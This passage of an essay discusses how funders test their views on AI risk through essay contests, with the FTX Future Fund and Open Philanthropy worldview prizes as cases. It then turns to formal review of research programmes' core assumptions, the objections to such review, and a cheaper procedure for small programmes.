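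A large payment would have shown that a particular argument had changed the fund's mind, but the lack of one would have shown much less. Entrants had only three months, and the fund said that it would not read everything, would rely partly on people it trusted to choose which entries deserved attention, and would not explain individual decisions. Suppose a decisive objection existed, with a 50% chance that someone would write it up in time, a 60% chance that the fund would then read it, and a 50% chance that the judges would then accept it. The contest would have exposed the error only 15% of the time. If nobody won, a reader who had been 50% confident in the fund's view should have become only 54% confident.

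The fund judged the contest itself, and Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit to a mistake. He added a second panel, made up of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the fund would pay at least $200,000. This was a good safeguard because it would expose any refusal by the fund to change its mind, and it gave critics a reason to enter despite their doubts.

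Readers found other weaknesses. One had started writing an entry but didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs to address, since they had both probably read the same arguments. Others thought the best objections fell outside the three questions, such as the objection that nobody could do much to reduce the risk. Another disliked the thresholds because, if two essays each moved the fund halfway to one, the second might win everything or neither might win anything, and because an entrant with evidence on both sides would do best to present only one. He proposed paying in proportion to the change. Someone replied that a tenth of the change is worth only about a hundredth as much to a decision-maker. That is a fair defence of large thresholds for a funder, but not for a test of an argument.

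The contest never produced a verdict. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment seemed very unlikely. The contest can therefore inform the design of similar prizes, but we can't tell from it whether critics could have won.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023, partly so that people who had prepared entries for the first one would not have wasted their work. It offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays on when AGI would arrive or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Its own staff judged the entries. It kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one person's beliefs, but it published the range of the judges' probabilities. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50%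 for existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

The rules had no thresholds. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the decision and clarifying concepts for 33%, so an essay could win without changing anyone's probability. This made the prizes easier to award but the result harder to interpret.

Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 entries. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and a second prize went to one that put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%. Some readers concluded that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. Schukraft replied that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own views, so it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical than the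 judges. He wouldn't say the entries had moved the judges' views "a ton".

He is right that the winners' scepticism is not evidence that the risk is low, because judges who set out to reward good criticism will pick mostly critical essays whether the risk is high or low. But his reply leaves the contest with no clear result. According to the announcement, the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and other judges might reasonably have chosen other winners. Mowshowitz complained in the comments that readers couldn't tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. Another commenter asked for updated probabilities. Schukraft said that Open Philanthropy had no single view, but it could still have published the judges' new range beside the old one.

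Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which the funder considered the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. The institute had not entered the contest, and its challenge came from a structured study. This suggests that a funder looking for criticism may do better to pay for such studies than for essays. But the award is not strong evidence of independence, because Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022.

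### Objections to formal review

Eight reviewers who each worked for 20 hours at $150 an hour would cost $24,000, which is 0.6% of the $3.75 million grant that Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI in 2017. A large programme can therefore afford the reviewers, but it may struggle to find enough qualified people, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's HOL paper. The full procedure makes most sense for core assumptions, because more people can judge them and they change less often than technical results.

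Researchers also complain that registered reports are time-consuming, according to *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency*. But the format saves time as well. *Cortex* rejects about 90% of ordinary papers, whose authors then have to try elsewhere. It rejects only 10% of registered reports at the first stage and none at the second, according to *Editorial Perspective*. A programme could save time in a similar way if one clear review replaced several whose meaning people disputed for years.

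Some research may be too young for outsiders to judge, as continental drift was in 1930. "Too early to say" is then a legitimate verdict, and the worked example includes one like it. Even before there are any results, reviewers of registered reports judge whether a question is worth asking and whether the method could answer it. A young programme can ask for the same kind of review. It should also name a date by which outsiders ought to see results if its core assumption is true, since otherwise it can claim to be too young indefinitely. Until that date, it shouldn't quote outsiders' praise.

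The most difficult objection is that researchers will learn to please reviewers. They could choose safer questions, imitate the style of the reviewers' own field or avoid conclusions that sound strange. The risk is greater if the same people review the programme every year and its budget depends on what they say. Choosing reviewers by lot helps, because researchers don't know in advance whose taste to satisfy. Organisers can also test whether reviewers are rewarding style by including well-written control pieces with a serious flaw.

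The funder can reduce the temptation further by making a bad verdict less harmful to the researchers. In the worked example, the funder responds to a bad verdict by moving money towards testing the assumption, which the same team could do. Registered reports go further because the journal commits to publishing a study before its results exist, and *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes trials in which researchers applied for funding and publication at the same time. These measures don't remove the temptation, because researchers still want the reviewers to approve their plans. A programme should therefore have a formal review of its core assumption only every few years, or when a large decision depends on it.

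### A cheaper version

A programme with little money can do just the first three steps and the last. Supporters and critics write one page that names the assumption, lists the verdicts, gives both sets of probabilities and states what each side will change. They post it publicly, ask three randomly chosen reviewers to pick a verdict and explain it, and publish all three answers.

Using three reviewers instead of eight loses less than it seems to. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, three are equivalent to 1.9 independent reviewers and eight to 2.6. The programme can also ask AI systems to look for errors first. GPT-5.5 found 66 to 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors at a cost of about 30 cents a paper, and Zubeldia and colleagues found that most of the systems they tested had false-positive rates below 10%. The human reviewers could then concentrate on the core assumption and what the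 authors left out.

The main loss is the full set of control pieces, without which the stated probabilities are only guesses about the reviewers. Asking reviewers to pick the sound argument from each of five matched pairs of one-page arguments would recover some of the missing information in about an hour. A reviewer who couldn't tell a sound argument from a flawed one would have only a 3% chance of getting all five right.

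If even this is too much, the two sides should at least exchange their probabilities. They may find that neither expects any possible verdict to change its mind, and they can then look for a better question before they spend anything on reviewers.
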